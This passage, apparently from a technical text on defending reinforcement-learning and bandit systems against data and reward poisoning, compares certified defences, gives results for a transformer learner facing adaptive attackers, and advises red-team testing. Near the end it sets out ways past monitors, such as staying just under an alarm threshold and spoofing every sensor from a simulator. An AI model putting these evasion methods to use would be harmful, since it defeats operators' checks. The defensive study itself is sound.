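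Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base their certificates on differential privacy. If noise in the training hides the effect of any few trajectories, then a few false trajectories can't do much damage either. The guarantee for total reward is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) [ J(clean) − bδ ]

where J is the expected total reward, b is the highest total possible, and ε and δ describe the privacy of as many trajectories as the attacker can change. Suppose δ is negligible and each changed trajectory adds 0.01 to ε. With 69 changes ε is 0.69, and the policy keeps at least half of its expected reward. The guarantee covers the average over the random noise in training, so a single training run could do worse. Unlike COPA, this method allows random environments and continuous actions such as steering angles.

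Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the reward in Freeway with up to 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. The comparison is misleading because the COPA figure seems to come from its original, much larger dataset. Liu and colleagues' dataset has only 976 trajectories, and 0.008 per cent of that is less than one trajectory. Their method tolerates about 70 poisoned trajectories and COPA about 10, which is still a clear improvement, but by a factor of seven instead of 900.

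They also tested both methods on how many changed trajectories an average decision could tolerate:

| Game | Method | Reward without an attack | Changes an average decision tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary training | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Privacy, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Privacy, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Ordinary training | 385 | No guarantee |
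| Breakout | COPA | 326 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy, medium noise | 321 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy, high noise | 268 | 16.9 |

In Freeway, the privacy method gives far stronger guarantees for the same reward. In Breakout, the two methods are almost equal at medium noise, and the stronger guarantee at high noise reduces the reward by nearly a third. Breakout is probably more typical of difficult tasks, because the player must react quickly and a few moments decide the game. Neither method protects against an attacker who can change more trajectories than the certificate covers or tamper with the training program.

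### When to pay for a guarantee

A defence with a guarantee can add more regret than the attack it guards against. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tested Xu and colleagues' robust version of Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. With the setting that the theory recommends when the amount of corruption is known, the robust version had a regret of about 84 over 500 steps without an attack. The ordinary version had a regret of about 9, which rose only to about 28 when an attack altered 10 per cent of rewards. A less cautious setting reduced the robust version's regret without an attack to about 10, but it then resisted attacks hardly better than the ordinary version.

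Some robust methods also suit only certain kinds of reward. One variant of UCB protects its averages by ignoring a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards for each action. If the news site ignored the top and bottom 10 per cent, it would discard most of the clicks on A and all of the clicks on B. At 15 per cent, it would discard every click on both articles and could no longer tell them apart.

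Sometimes switching to another standard algorithm is enough. In Walker2D, the strongest attack by Qiu and colleagues cut the return of a policy trained with CQL to 681, but it cut the return of one trained with IQL, another common offline algorithm, only from 1,779 to 1,197. Under the mildest attack, however, CQL had the higher return, 2,693 compared with 1,527 for IQL. The better choice therefore depends on how much of the data an attacker could realistically change, which is one reason to estimate the corruption budget before choosing an algorithm.

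### What to release

Developers can publish a model's weights, show users the probability of each action, or show only the chosen action. Releasing less hinders observers, but also makes flaws harder for honest outsiders to find. If the main concern is protecting the people in the training data, differential privacy does so whatever the developers release.

Developers should also consider what they tell contributors about rejected data. If a site immediately tells users that it has rejected a rating, an attacker can vary the rating until the site accepts it. Withholding this information slows the attacker down, but honest users can't correct mistakes they don't know about.

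A defence shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works, because former employees may tell them and users may find out by experimenting. The site can publish its rules for rejecting ratings and keep secret only what it can easily change, such as which ratings it will pick at random to check more closely.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning* shows how a test with the wrong attacker can favour the wrong defence. The system is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, trained on many bandit problems. At each step it reads a list of its past actions and rewards and chooses the next action. It can therefore learn about a new problem while its parameters stay fixed, but false rewards in the list can mislead it.

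The researchers trained one version against non-adaptive attackers, whose changes depend only on the latest action and reward. They trained another against adaptive attackers, transformers that read the whole history before each change. They then tested the models on new problems with five actions and 500 steps, where choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. The table shows the average regret when the attackers could alter 10 per cent of the rewards.

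| Learner | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no hardening | 12.1 | 22.2 | 60.2 |
| Transformer hardened against non-adaptive attacks | 11.8 | 14.1 | 44.6 |
| Transformer hardened against adaptive attacks | 16.7 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| UCB that ignores extreme rewards | 9.2 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

A developer who tested only non-adaptive attacks would choose the version with a regret of 14.1 over the one with 19.6. Under adaptive attacks, the first version's regret is 44.6, more than twice the second's. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 27 to 62, but the interval lies entirely above the second version's, which ends at about 26. When the attackers could alter 40 per cent of the rewards, the gap widened, with regrets of 88.1 for the first version and 37.1 for the second.

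Hardening against adaptive attacks seems to raise regret by about five points when nobody attacks, though that difference could be due to chance. The results also don't show how the hardened model would perform against a stronger attacker. The adaptive attackers had the same network design as the model they attacked, and a better-designed attacker might find weaknesses they missed.

To test a defence properly, developers should give the tester everything a well-informed attacker might know, including the code and any thresholds. The tester also needs a budget based on what real attackers could change, a concrete goal, and time to adjust the attack when it fails. For the defences described here, the tester might:

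- find out what it costs to buy 500 accounts, if the company limits ratings per account;
- report a click rate just close enough to the honest ones for the server to include it;
- delete 46 clicks a night, if the alarm goes off at 47; or
- poison the offline dataset and measure performance only after fine-tuning has begun.

The most useful result is the attack budget at which the defence fails. If it fails at 400 false ratings a day, the company can compare that figure with the number it expects attackers to submit. A report that the defence passed may mean only that the tester gave up early. After each improvement, the tester should develop a new attack, because repeating the old one shows only whether the developers have fixed the old problem.

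### Observations that look normal

Once a policy is in use, operators can also check its sensors for false readings. The simplest check is for values outside the normal range. This would miss the trigger that Zhao and colleagues designed, but checking whether related readings agree might catch it.

Operators can also check whether each reading could have followed from the one before. If an agent in square 2 of the corridor moves down and the sensor then reports square 1, something is wrong. To avoid this check, an attacker has to keep the false readings consistent with the agent's actions.

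An attacker who controls every sensor and has an accurate simulator can hide an attack perfectly. The attacker runs the simulator alongside the real system, feeds it the agent's actions, and shows the agent the simulated readings. Those readings follow from the agent's actions with exactly the normal probability, so no statistical test of them can reveal the attack, even while the real robot is driving into a wall. The operator needs a source of information that the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate camera or a person who occasionally looks at the robot. This adds to the cost, but the source can be crude, because it only has to show that the robot is not where its sensor readings place it.

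Attackers who act in the environment don't need to falsify readings. When the adversarial blocker lay on the ground, the runner's observations of it were accurate, so a detector could report only that the situation was unusual. If a delivery robot stopped whenever it detected something unusual, anyone could halt it by lying down on the pavement.
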